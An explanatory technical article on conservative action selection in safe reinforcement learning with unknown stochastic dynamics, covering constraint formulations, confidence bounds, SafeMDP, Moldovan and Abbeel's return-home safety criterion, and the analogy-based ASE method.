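# Conservative action selection in reinforcement learning with unknown, stochastic dynamics and no safe policy given in advance

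## Acting safely before the dynamics are known

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm, either once it has finished learning or, more demandingly, while it is still learning. Conservative action selection is a way to meet the stricter requirement. The agent takes an action only when existing knowledge justifies the belief that the action is safe, and otherwise does something else, even if the untried action might have earned more reward. The problem is hardest when the effects of actions are initially unknown and partly random, and the agent has no policy already known to be safe to fall back on.

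The danger comes from trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration rules, which pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, make no attempt to avoid actions that could destroy the agent or trap it. This does little harm in a video game, which can be restarted, but a drone's crash into a building cannot be undone.

### States, policies and constraints

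Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function, which is the rule giving the probability of each next state after an action in a state. Another name for the transition function is the dynamics. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. An episode runs for a fixed number of steps, T. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given state to the end of the episode:

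V(s) = E[ r(s_t, a_t) + r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ], starting from s_t = s

The E is an average over all the random outcomes that could occur while the agent follows the policy. If the transition function were known, the best policy could be computed from it, but a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate what it needs from the states and rewards it observes.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a measure of harm to a Markov decision process. This can be a cost c(s, a), which rises with the harm done, or a safety function g(s, a), which is 1 when the state-action pair is safe and 0 when it is unsafe. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy a safety constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to state such a constraint. The differences between three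 kinds of constraint matter most for an agent that is still learning.

- A budget constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode: E[ c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ] ≤ ξ. It permits single bad steps, provided there are few enough of them on average.
- A per-step constraint requires the action taken now to be safe: Pr{ g(s_t, a_t) = 1 } ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated probability of failure. Later steps do not enter into it. Torque limits on a motor and caps on a single drug dose have this form.
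- A long-term constraint requires every action from now to the end of the episode to be safe, with a stated joint probability: Pr{ g(s_τ, a_τ) = 1 for every τ from t to T } ≥ 1 − δ.

To show how a per-step constraint can differ from a long-term one, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, imagine a car travelling at 100 km/h, one metre from a brick wall. The car covers that metre in 0.036 seconds, and even braking at five times the acceleration of gravity (5 g) would take almost eight metres, so no available action is safe. Ordinary brakes and tyres manage about 1 g and need about 39 metres, so if the driver can only brake, the crash was already certain at 30 metres. Yet every action up to that point may have satisfied the per-step constraint, because the car had not hit anything. At 30 metres the car is in an irrecoverable state,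 meaning that it has not failed yet but no policy can reliably avoid failure from there.

A budget constraint does not rule out the crash either. If a crash costs 1 and a policy crashes in one episode out of a hundred, its expected cost is 0.01, which any larger budget allows. However, a budget can be used to enforce a long-term constraint. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no greater than the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe. If every unsafe step costs 1 and every safe step 0, this sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 per episode caps the chance of any unsafe step at 5%. Wachi, Shen and Sui call this a conservative approximation because it also excludes policies that the long-term constraint would allow. For example, a robot that drives into a puddle in one episode out of 25 and then spends ten unsafe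 steps getting out has a 4% chance of an unsafe episode, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the budget.

Looser budgets give no such protection, because an agent allowed two unsafe steps per episode could still have an accident in every episode. This explains why *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative form as more lenient, and derives bounds indicating that an agent gets a better trade-off between reward and safety by working with the probability directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure over an episode, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

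Surveys disagree about whether per-step or cumulative constraints are harder to satisfy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates per-step constraints as significantly harder, because the policy has to stay in the safe region regardless of randomness. Wachi, Shen and Sui rate them as easier, both in theory and in practice. The two surveys seem to be describing different difficulties. It is easy to check one action against one limit but hard to ensure that a permissible action will exist at every later step, and a per-step constraint applied only to the present action doesn't ensure this. If each step were safe with probability exactly 1, the whole episode would be safe too, but if the agent tolerates even a small risk per step, the risk over the episode grows quickly.

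### Ignorance, randomness and compounding risk

An agent can be unsure what an action will do because it does not know the dynamics well or because the dynamics are random. Suppose a wheeled robot on an icy slope slips in one move out of ten, but does not know this rate at first. Data reduce its ignorance. After 100 moves, a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points on each side of the estimate, and after 10,000 moves about 0.6. The robot still slips in one move out of ten, however well it knows the rate. As it learns, it can therefore relax the extra caution it took because the rate was uncertain, but it still has to allow for the slips themselves.

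Even reducible uncertainty shrinks slowly when the event is a rare accident. Drug researchers face the same problem with side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the usual rule that if none of n participants suffered the event, and n is larger than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of an event in a trial does not show that the drug cannot cause it. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 with n = 100 gives p = 0.0295, so 100 trials without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate near 3%.

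Risks compound over an episode. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, whatever happened before it, then 50 steps are all safe with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of 50 safe steps, the agent needs about 99.9% at each step (0.95^(1/50) = 0.99897). The union bound gives nearly the same requirement without assuming anything about how the steps depend on one another. If each step has a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe step in 50 is at most 5%.

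| Chance that one step is safe | Chance that 50 steps are all safe | Accident-free trials needed to establish the per-step figure at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | 99 |
| 99% | 60% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 29,956 |

The trials in the last column repeat the same action in the same state, and a robot has a great many states. A worse problem is that an action with a true accident rate of 0.1% has a 95% chance of causing at least one accident in 2,995 trials. An agent that tests an action until it can certify it as safe enough will probably have caused an accident by then. The agent therefore needs evidence from a source other than repeating the dangerous action.

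Whatever evidence the agent uses, it has to act before that evidence is complete, and the usual tool for this is the confidence bound. From its observations, the agent computes lower and upper bounds that contain the true value of some unknown quantity with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on the dangerous side is called pessimistic, because the true value is, with high probability, at least as safe. A conservative agent takes an action only if even the pessimistic bound respects the safety limit, and the distance between its estimate and that limit is its safety margin. Ordinary exploration algorithms often act on the optimistic bound instead, because they are designed to find actions that turn out better than expected.

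The same approach works for the dynamics. The plausible models are all the transition functions consistent with the data at a stated confidence. An action that is safe under every plausible model is safe under the true one with that confidence. This requires the bounds to hold jointly, for all the states and times at which the agent relies on them. With 50 separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one fails can be far above 5%, just as risk can accumulate over 50 safe-looking steps. Algorithms with a joint guarantee therefore have to use wider intervals.

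### Why the agent must know something in advance

An agent needs prior knowledge to act safely, however careful its statistics are. Suppose it must choose between two untried actions that look exactly alike, one of which is fatal. The left action is fatal in one possible world, and the right action is fatal in another that is otherwise identical. Before its first choice, the agent has observed the same things in both worlds, so it picks left with the same probability p in both. It dies with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so its risk of death is at least one half in at least one of them. This is true of any algorithm, because the agent can only tell the worlds apart by seeing the outcome of its choice.

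Researchers call this the heaven-or-hell problem and usually state it in terms of regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that satisfies the same safety constraint. Here the danger shows up in the reward, so no separate constraint is needed. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016), one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. If the agent knows everything except which action is which, and both possibilities are equally likely, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to time. Theorists normally ask for sublinear regret, where the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces at least linear regret, and notes that no algorithm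 can guarantee to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can refuse to act. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing task policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that committing is beneficial on one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. Suppose that over T rounds every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. The agent's knowledge is then consistent with a good world, where committing always earns 1, and a bad world, where it always earns 1 − LT. An agent that never commits loses T in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the bad one, so the regret averaged over the two worlds is linear in T either way. Always abstaining avoids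 harm, but in a wholly unfamiliar world it also prevents the agent from finding out that the task was harmless. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. If the distances of the inputs have an infinite average, there are reward functions for which any algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret.

Much of standard learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because the environment resets from time to time or because the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that some work avoids the problem less obviously, by measuring regret only against the best the agent could do from its current state, whatever errors led it there. By that standard, an agent trapped in a state where every action is equally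 bad counts as successful, so the measure is of little use when the aim is to avoid such states.

Acting safely can require very little prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A tiny bit of prior knowledge is enough to see that the book is safer. Methods for safe exploration use several forms of prior knowledge, often in combination.

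- A starting safe set. A safe set is a set of state-action pairs, all safe, which the agent can remain inside whatever chance does. A robot standing still on level ground may have one.
- Similarity between states. The designer assumes that safety, or the effect of an action, changes only gradually from one state to a nearby one. The mathematical form is Lipschitz continuity: a difference in the output is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. Without some such regularity, evidence about one state has no bearing on any other.
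- A prior over models, meaning a probability distribution over transition functions that the agent holds before it has data. The prior has to carry real information. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent with a completely uninformative prior and a very strict risk limit could not tell safe actions from unsafe ones. It picked at random, and if the random pick happened to bring it no closer to danger, it took that action to be the safest.
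- A safe baseline policy, known before learning to satisfy the safety constraint. This is a strong assumption if it has to supply a safe action in every state. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto bring up the car at the wall precisely to show that such an action may not exist.
- A mentor, usually a human, whom the agent can ask to choose in its place.

These assumptions differ so much in strength that a guarantee means little unless one knows which of them it requires. To compare the methods, one can ask what the agent must know at the start, how it infers the effect of its current action on later safety, and how much reward it gives up by being cautious.

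A proved regret bound precisely limits how much reward the agent loses relative to a benchmark that obeys the same constraint. Regret therefore leaves out any reward that the constraint rules out. An agent that breaks the constraint can earn more than the benchmark, so low regret can't be judged a good result without a count of violations.

### SafeMDP: growing a safe set from a known start

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an early method for safe exploration. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must stay in states where this value is above a limit h. It can take noisy measurements of the value in the states it visits. The agent starts with a small set of states that it knows are safe and can move between freely, and it aims to map every state it can safely reach.

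The inference uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given measurements at some points, it provides a best estimate and a standard deviation at every other point, and the standard deviation is larger further from the data. A kernel function specifies how quickly the similarity between two states decreases with distance. SafeMDP then repeats the following steps.

1. For every state, compute a confidence interval for the safety value, equal to the estimate plus or minus √β standard deviations. Intersect it with the earlier intervals, so that the set of states classified as safe never shrinks.
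2. Classify a state s as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set has a pessimistic bound high enough to cover the distance between them: l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Of these states, keep only those that the agent can reach from the current safe set and from which it can return through safe states.
4. Among the states that remain, find the ones where a favourable measurement would allow the set to grow. Travel to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path, and measure there.

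The agent stops when no such state is left or when the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen accuracy ε. If the safety function is as smooth as the assumptions require, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has found the whole safely reachable region, up to ε. To make this guarantee hold jointly over the entire trajectory, Turchetta and colleagues let the multiplier β grow over time, so the intervals narrow more slowly than they would with a fixed β. SafeMDP explores without pursuing any reward, so the drawback is the additional measurements it needs. The bound on the total number of measurements rises with the size of the safe region, the accuracy demanded, and how sharply safety may vary between neighbouring states.

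Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. The rover can manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25 to leave a margin. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path onwards, and a version without the safety limit crossed the edge of the crater and ended in an unsafe action. The result supports the design but does not fully test the theorem, because the experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. Each step beyond the known region uses up some of the "probability budget" for failure, and the intervals that respect this budget made the rover explore very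 cautiously. Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed β at 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations on either side, which aims at safety in each iteration rather than over all iterations jointly.

The rover does not know the ground's height, but it knows that the action "up" moves it exactly one square up every time. Because each action has one known successor, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find a route back. The agent cannot plan such a route if it doesn't know where its actions lead. With stochastic transitions, it may also fail to follow the route it plans. For example, if each of 20 moves home has a 2% chance of going astray, the rover completes the planned route only two times in three. A slip can also put it in a state whose safety it has never assessed. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto therefore judge it essentially difficult to extend SafeMDP and related methods to unknown, stochastic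 transitions.

An agent can explore safely without knowing the transitions in advance if they are deterministic and similar actions in similar states lead to similar results. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) makes this similarity assumption instead of assuming a known transition model, which it considers restrictive for robots in unfamiliar places. Its agent also begins in a known safe set, and it counts a state as safe if it can get back from there to the starting set. If action a′ in state s′ once led to s″, then action a in state s must land within a radius L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′) of s″. Each past observation gives one such circle, the true outcome lies where all the circles overlap, and the agent acts only if the whole overlap is inside the safe set. The resulting guarantee is absolute and involves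 no δ, because under deterministic dynamics a single observation shows what an action will always do in a state, whereas under stochastic dynamics it shows only one possible outcome.

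## Keeping a way back to the starting state (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012)

SafeMDP can require a safe return route because the outcome of every action is known in advance. Four years earlier, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined safety as the ability to return to the starting state, for an agent that does not know the dynamics and whose actions have random outcomes. This definition needs no list of dangerous states, because the danger is being unable to return.

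Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (Moldovan and Abbeel call such a process ergodic). An algorithm can then explore by favouring the states it has visited least. The assumption fails for a skier who descends into a valley without a lift and cannot get back up. People seem to allow for this risk without any theory. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time keeps it low enough to land safely if shut down.

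### Safety as the chance of getting home

The agent starts in a home state s_0 with a prior over transition functions, called its belief β, which it updates as observations come in. It explores by following an outbound policy π_o. At a random moment someone recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The chance of a recall at each step is 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999, the value in the Mars experiment below, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

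E_β[ Pr( the agent reaches s_0 | π_o until the recall, then π_r ) ] ≥ δ

In this definition δ is the required chance of success, so a higher δ is safer. (In the constraints above, it stood for the tolerated chance of failure.)

The probability inside the brackets covers the random outcomes of actions and the random time of the recall, under one particular transition function. E_β then averages over all the transition functions the agent considers possible. A single number therefore limits the combined risk from chance and from not knowing the dynamics. A level of 0.98 could mean a 2% risk of failing to return under every possible transition function, or no risk under most of them and certain failure under a few that make up 2% of the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require a return with certainty, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck will break the system.

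The definition requires only that the agent gets back eventually. Harm that leaves it able to return doesn't count, unless the designer models that harm as a state with no way out. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires a return within a fixed number of steps. Their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, or require a minimum expected reward. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they suggest using the minimum reward for a chemical plant where process settings are being tested but revenue must still cover expenses.

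### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example where it is impossible to label states and actions as safe or unsafe and simply forbid the unsafe ones. Two policies take the same action from the starting state and pass through the same state B. One then moves back and forth between states from which it can still return, and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that may drop the agent into a state with no exit, and ends up there with probability 1. Neither B nor the action that leads to it can be labeled safe or unsafe, because safety depends on what the agent does next and how often. A 10% chance of falling from a cliff path may be acceptable once, but the chance of making ten crossings without a fall is only 35%. The objection applies to states that carry some tolerated risk, but not to a safe set, because chance can never push the agent out of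 one.

The δ-safe definition requires a single return policy, evaluated across the agent's whole belief. Another shortcut, checking only that each possible world has some return policy, would be too weak. Suppose the agent can go from the start to a state B, and the way back leads through an upper state U in one world and a lower state L in another, with both worlds equally likely. Each world has a return policy, so B passes the weaker test with certainty. But the agent at B doesn't know which world it is in, so either choice is wrong in one of them. The required policy is a fixed rule from states to actions, so the evaluation leaves out anything the agent might learn on the way back.

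Replacing the belief with its average, a single transition function that gives each outcome its mean probability, simplifies the problem but can make an unsafe policy look safe. Imagine a door that is either unlocked or locked for good, with equal probability. The agent's chance of getting out is 0.5, however often it pushes. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, independently of earlier pushes, so ten pushes succeed with probability 99.9%. Uncertainty about whether the door is locked has become randomness in each push, so repeated pushing appears to help. Moldovan and Abbeel give a three-state example in which a policy is unsafe under the belief but safe under the mean. They object on these grounds to earlier methods that based safety on the best estimate of the dynamics and ignored its uncertainty.

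### Why the agent cannot check safety exactly

The definition that remains after these examples is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist for an arbitrary belief is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves one in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

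The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into the problem of returning home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. The task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one entry in every clause true. In the translated version, the agent walks from home to a state S and waits there for the recall. To get back, it must pass through one state for each clause, and it can leave that state only if at least one entry in the clause is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. It can therefore be intractable to tell whether the agent has a small chance of return or none, even for a single outbound policy.

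The difficulty comes from correlation. One variable can determine whether steps in several places are open, so one step being open may imply that a later one is closed. If the transition probabilities are known, this difficulty disappears, and Moldovan and Abbeel write the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can give the exact answer for every belief, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. A cautious algorithm, which certifies only δ-safe policies but misses some of them, could still be efficient.

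### A bound the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel build such an algorithm by going back to the average model and subtracting a correction for what the averaging hides. Let V_P(s′) be the chance of getting home from state s′ if P is the true transition function. For an action a in state s, let P(s′) be the probability that it leads to s′, and p(s′) the mean of P(s′) under the belief. Each possible next state then contributes the following to the chance of getting home:

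E_β[ P(s′) V_P(s′) ] = p(s′) E_β[ V_P(s′) ] + E_β[ (P(s′) − p(s′)) V_P(s′) ]

A planner that used only the average model would leave out the last term. This term is hard to compute, because it depends on how the agent's uncertainty about the present step is related to its uncertainty about the rest of the route. But V_P is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. When P(s′) is below its mean, the product (P(s′) − p(s′)) V_P(s′) cannot be lower than P(s′) − p(s′). When P(s′) is above its mean, the product cannot be lower than 0. Adding up these worst cases over all next states gives the correction:

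σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

This is never positive and needs no knowledge of the route ahead. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that if the agent plans with the mean transition function and adds σ at every step, the result is a lower bound on the true chance of return, for any policy. (The theorem in the conference version has "max" where "min" is meant. Its algorithm has the right sign.)

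Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that a step home is certain to succeed, and with probability 0.1 that it is certain to fail and leave the agent stranded. The mean probability of reaching home is 0.9. If the step is certain to fail, the true probability of reaching home is 0, which is 0.9 below the mean, and this adds 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 to the correction. The mean probability of being stranded is 0.1. If the step is certain to succeed, the true probability of being stranded is 0, which is 0.1 below the mean, and this adds 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. The total correction of −0.18 lowers the certified chance of return from 0.9 to 0.72.

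If a failed step only leaves the agent where it was, it can try again. With unlimited retries, the agent is certain to get back under the average model, although the true chance is still 0.9. With the correction, the certified chance v satisfies v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18, which gives v = 0.8, so the bound doubles the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.2. More generally, if the step is always possible with probability p and otherwise never possible, the equation gives v = 2p − 1, which again doubles the probability of failure.

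The correction penalises ignorance but not known randomness. If the agent knew that the step succeeds with probability 0.9, P(s′) would equal its mean in every possible world and σ would be zero. The penalty grows large, though, when the agent is ignorant about the whole route. Suppose the route has four steps like the one in the first example, and any failure is final. By the union bound, the true chance of getting home is at least 0.6, however the steps are related, but the certificate guarantees only about 0.04. With a fifth step, the certificate is negative and guarantees nothing. In practice, then, the agent has to know most of its way home before it leaves.

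With the correction in hand, the agent plans in two stages and then acts.

1. It plans the way home. In the average model, it sets a reward of 1 for reaching s_0, where the process ends, and adds σ for every step before that. The policy with the highest value becomes the return policy, and its value v(s) is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from s.
2. It plans the exploration. It maximises reward plus an exploration bonus, an artificial reward for visiting poorly known states, subject to the constraint that the expected sum of γ^t [ (1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t) ] is at least δ. The factor (1 − γ)γ^t is the chance that the recall comes at step t. The correction enters a second time because the agent is also unsure where its outbound policy will take it.
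3. It takes one action, observes the result, updates its belief and plans again.

The stages can be separated because the return policy affects the constraint only through v. Each stage is a linear program. The exploration plan usually chooses at random among several actions, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in tests, so Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent take the safest of the proposed actions. The method does not specify a particular bonus, so the constraint can be added to any exploration algorithm that uses one.

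As published, the algorithm resets the home state to the agent's current position at every step. At δ = 1 this is harmless, because an agent that is certain to be able to return to each previous position is also certain to be able to return to the start. At lower values of δ, the risks can accumulate. With δ = 0.98, for example, if ten successive plans each took the full 2% risk allowed and the risks were independent, the chance of being able to return to the start would be about 82%.

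### Hills, cliffs and a simulated Mars rover

The first experiments use a grid where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can always move down to a neighbouring square, but it can climb only one level at a time, and a failed attempt leaves it where it is. It sees the heights of the squares next to it and considers all five heights equally likely for the rest. Its exploration bonus, adapted from the R-MAX algorithm, is proportional to the number of unknown squares a move would reveal.

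On one map, the explorer without a safety constraint went down a drop and got stuck before it had seen everything, while the safe explorer avoided irreversible moves and uncovered the whole map. On another, the safe explorer at first refused a move because it knew no way back, then explored elsewhere, found a way back and made the move. A third map shows how much caution the correction adds. A move east was attractive, and the way back was blocked for only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the true chance of return was 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel report that their explorer made the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower, which matches 2p − 1 for p = 0.8.

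They also generated random maps with some squares walled off, ranging from 1,000 maps of 10 by 10 squares to 20 maps of 40 by 40. The safety constraint increased the share of these maps that the agent uncovered. An agent that traps itself early learns little afterwards, so caution can help it explore more in such worlds.

The larger experiment used terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, which Moldovan and Abbeel divided into 20 by 20 metre squares. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which is designed to stay upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only about 5 degrees without slipping. It can therefore drive down into many craters that it cannot leave. The prior came from satellite measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The simulated rover could measure heights from a distance, with a typical error of about 2 cm at 20 metres. Each run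 lasted 15,000 steps, and they scored it by how much it reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the terrain.

| Safety constraint | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| δ = 0.98, average model without correction | about as poor as with no constraint | 2.6 s |
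| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. The uncorrected average model, with a nominal safety level of 0.98, did no better than having no constraint, so the fault in the locked-door example also matters on realistic terrain.

In the constrained runs, the rover gathered only about a fifth as much information at the more cautious level of 0.98 as at 0.70. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring how much reward is lost through caution. The method has no regret bound, and Moldovan and Abbeel describe its exploration as "guaranteed safe, but potentially sub-optimal". The Mars figures come from a single area, and they measure information rather than how often a rover at each level would end up trapped.

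Turchetta and colleagues object that solving a large linear program at every step is computationally demanding even for small state spaces. At level 0.98, planning 15,000 steps takes about 24 hours, or six seconds per step. That is fast enough for a rover that needs many minutes to cross one 20-metre square, but too slow for a helicopter. SafeMDP avoids this computation by determining what is safe separately from what can be reached, which it can do because its transitions are known and deterministic.

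Both experiments use deterministic transitions. Given the heights, each move either always works or never does, so the agent is uncertain only about the map. The theorem also covers random transitions, but the experiments don't show that the method is practical for them.

### What the prior must contain

The agent's belief has to relate different places, so that observing one tells the agent something about others. Otherwise, the agent could find out whether a slope was climbable only by trying to climb it, perhaps from the bottom of a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call it critical for safety that the agent can learn about an action before reaching the state where it would take it. In their experiments, the agent can do this by measuring a square's height from a distance, because that height affects the moves to and from all the square's neighbours.

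Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, credit Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) as the only earlier work they know of that deals with unknown, stochastic dynamics. But they object that it assumes too much, because the agent must already have a function that computes the dynamics from observable features of a state. In the Mars rover example, the rover knows that it can cross a slope if it lies between −45 and 5 degrees, and is uncertain only about the slopes themselves.

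This is a fair description of the experiments, but the definition requires less. A belief may spread its probability over several rules, such as different climbing limits for sand and for rock, and the agent could learn which one holds. But the correction penalizes every step whose outcome is uncertain under these rules, and as the four-step example shows, a few such steps can use up the whole certificate. The method works best when the link between terrain and movement is almost fully known in advance.

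The guarantee also depends on the prior. Because δ is an average over the belief, it doesn't account for worlds to which the belief gives no weight. If the designer has left out loose sand on gentle slopes, the rover may enter a sandy hollow it cannot leave, even though its certified chance of return is 0.98. More observations help only if the belief gives some weight to the possibility of such sand.

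Later methods also require a way back but change what the agent has to know. Roderick and colleagues replace the known rule with a measure of similarity between actions, and require a return with probability 1 to a set of actions that the agent knows from the start to be safe. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) likewise require a guaranteed return to the initial safe set, through safe states only, when transitions are random. Their robot learns which states are safe but knows the transition probabilities beforehand. For robots with continuous motion, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes recent work that uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, so that the agent can always return to a safe state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every plan to end in the safe set under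 all the dynamics that the agent still considers possible, so an unlikely model can rule out a plan that Moldovan and Abbeel's average might have allowed.

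## Learning about dangerous actions from similar safe ones (ASE, 2021)

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could assess a slope from a distance because it already had a rule relating slope to movement. The algorithm Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) requires less prior knowledge. It must be told which actions work alike, but it can learn how they work by trying the safe ones. Roderick and colleagues compare their method to a tightrope walker who prepares to cross between two tall buildings by practising on a similar wire close to the ground, where a fall does no harm.

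The walker can fall from the low wire as often as she needs to while practicing, so she doesn't have to repeat a potentially dangerous action to establish that it is safe.

A tightrope walker knows without practice that hitting the street would kill her, but she has to learn whether a step on the wire could make her fall. Similarly, the agent in ASE knows the rewards in advance, including which state-action pairs are dangerous, and only the transition function is unknown.

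### When two actions are analogous

The designer gives ASE two things for each pair of state-action pairs. One is an analogy map, which matches the possible outcomes of one action with those of the other. For the tightrope, it matches "still balanced on the low wire" with "still balanced on the high wire", and "on the mat" with "falling to the street". The other is a number Δ, which limits how far the two sets of probabilities can differ. Let T(s′) be the probability that the untried action leads to s′, T̃ the same for the practised action, and α(s′) the practice outcome that corresponds to s′. The designer then guarantees that

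Σ_{s′} | T(s′) − T̃(α(s′)) | ≤ Δ

The sum lies between 0 and 2. If it is 0, the two actions behave identically apart from the names of the outcomes. A bound of 2 gives no information, since it holds for any two actions. Suppose a step on the low wire ends in a fall 3% of the time and a step on the high wire 5% of the time. The probabilities of falling differ by 0.02, as do the probabilities of staying balanced, so the sum is 0.04. In general, the probability of any single outcome can differ by at most Δ/2.

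This similarity differs from the one in SafeMDP, where nearby states have similar safety values. The two wires are similar only in how likely a fall is. Their safety values are very different, since a fall is harmless from one and fatal from the other. Analogous states also need not be close together. Two icy squares at opposite ends of a map can be analogous, while an icy square and the dry one next to it are not.

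The agent estimates the effects of an untried action from data on an analogous action, whose true outcome probabilities are within Δ of the untried action's. If the estimate is within e of the analogous action's true probabilities, then by the triangle inequality it is within e + Δ of the untried action's, so the agent widens the confidence interval by Δ.

A standard bound for an action with two outcomes gives a 95% radius of about 0.086 after 1,000 practice steps and 0.027 after 10,000. Adding Δ = 0.04 gives borrowed radii of 0.126 and 0.067. More practice shrinks the practice radius but not Δ, so the borrowed radius always stays above 0.04. If the agent later certifies the high wire and uses it, then after about 4,600 steps there, its own data will give a smaller radius than any amount of practice could.

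### Ruling out an outcome

To count an action as safe, ASE requires a closed set as well as a narrow interval. A set of state-action pairs is closed if every state that could follow a pair in the set has at least one action whose pair is also in the set. A closed set of harmless pairs is a safe set as defined earlier, because chance can never force the agent out of it. To prove that a set is closed, the agent must show that certain outcomes are impossible, which data alone cannot do. After 1,000 steps without a fall, the walker's chance of falling could still be 0.3%.

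ASE therefore assumes that the agent knows a minimum non-zero transition probability, p_min. Once the agent has shown that an outcome's probability is below p_min, it can conclude that the probability is zero.

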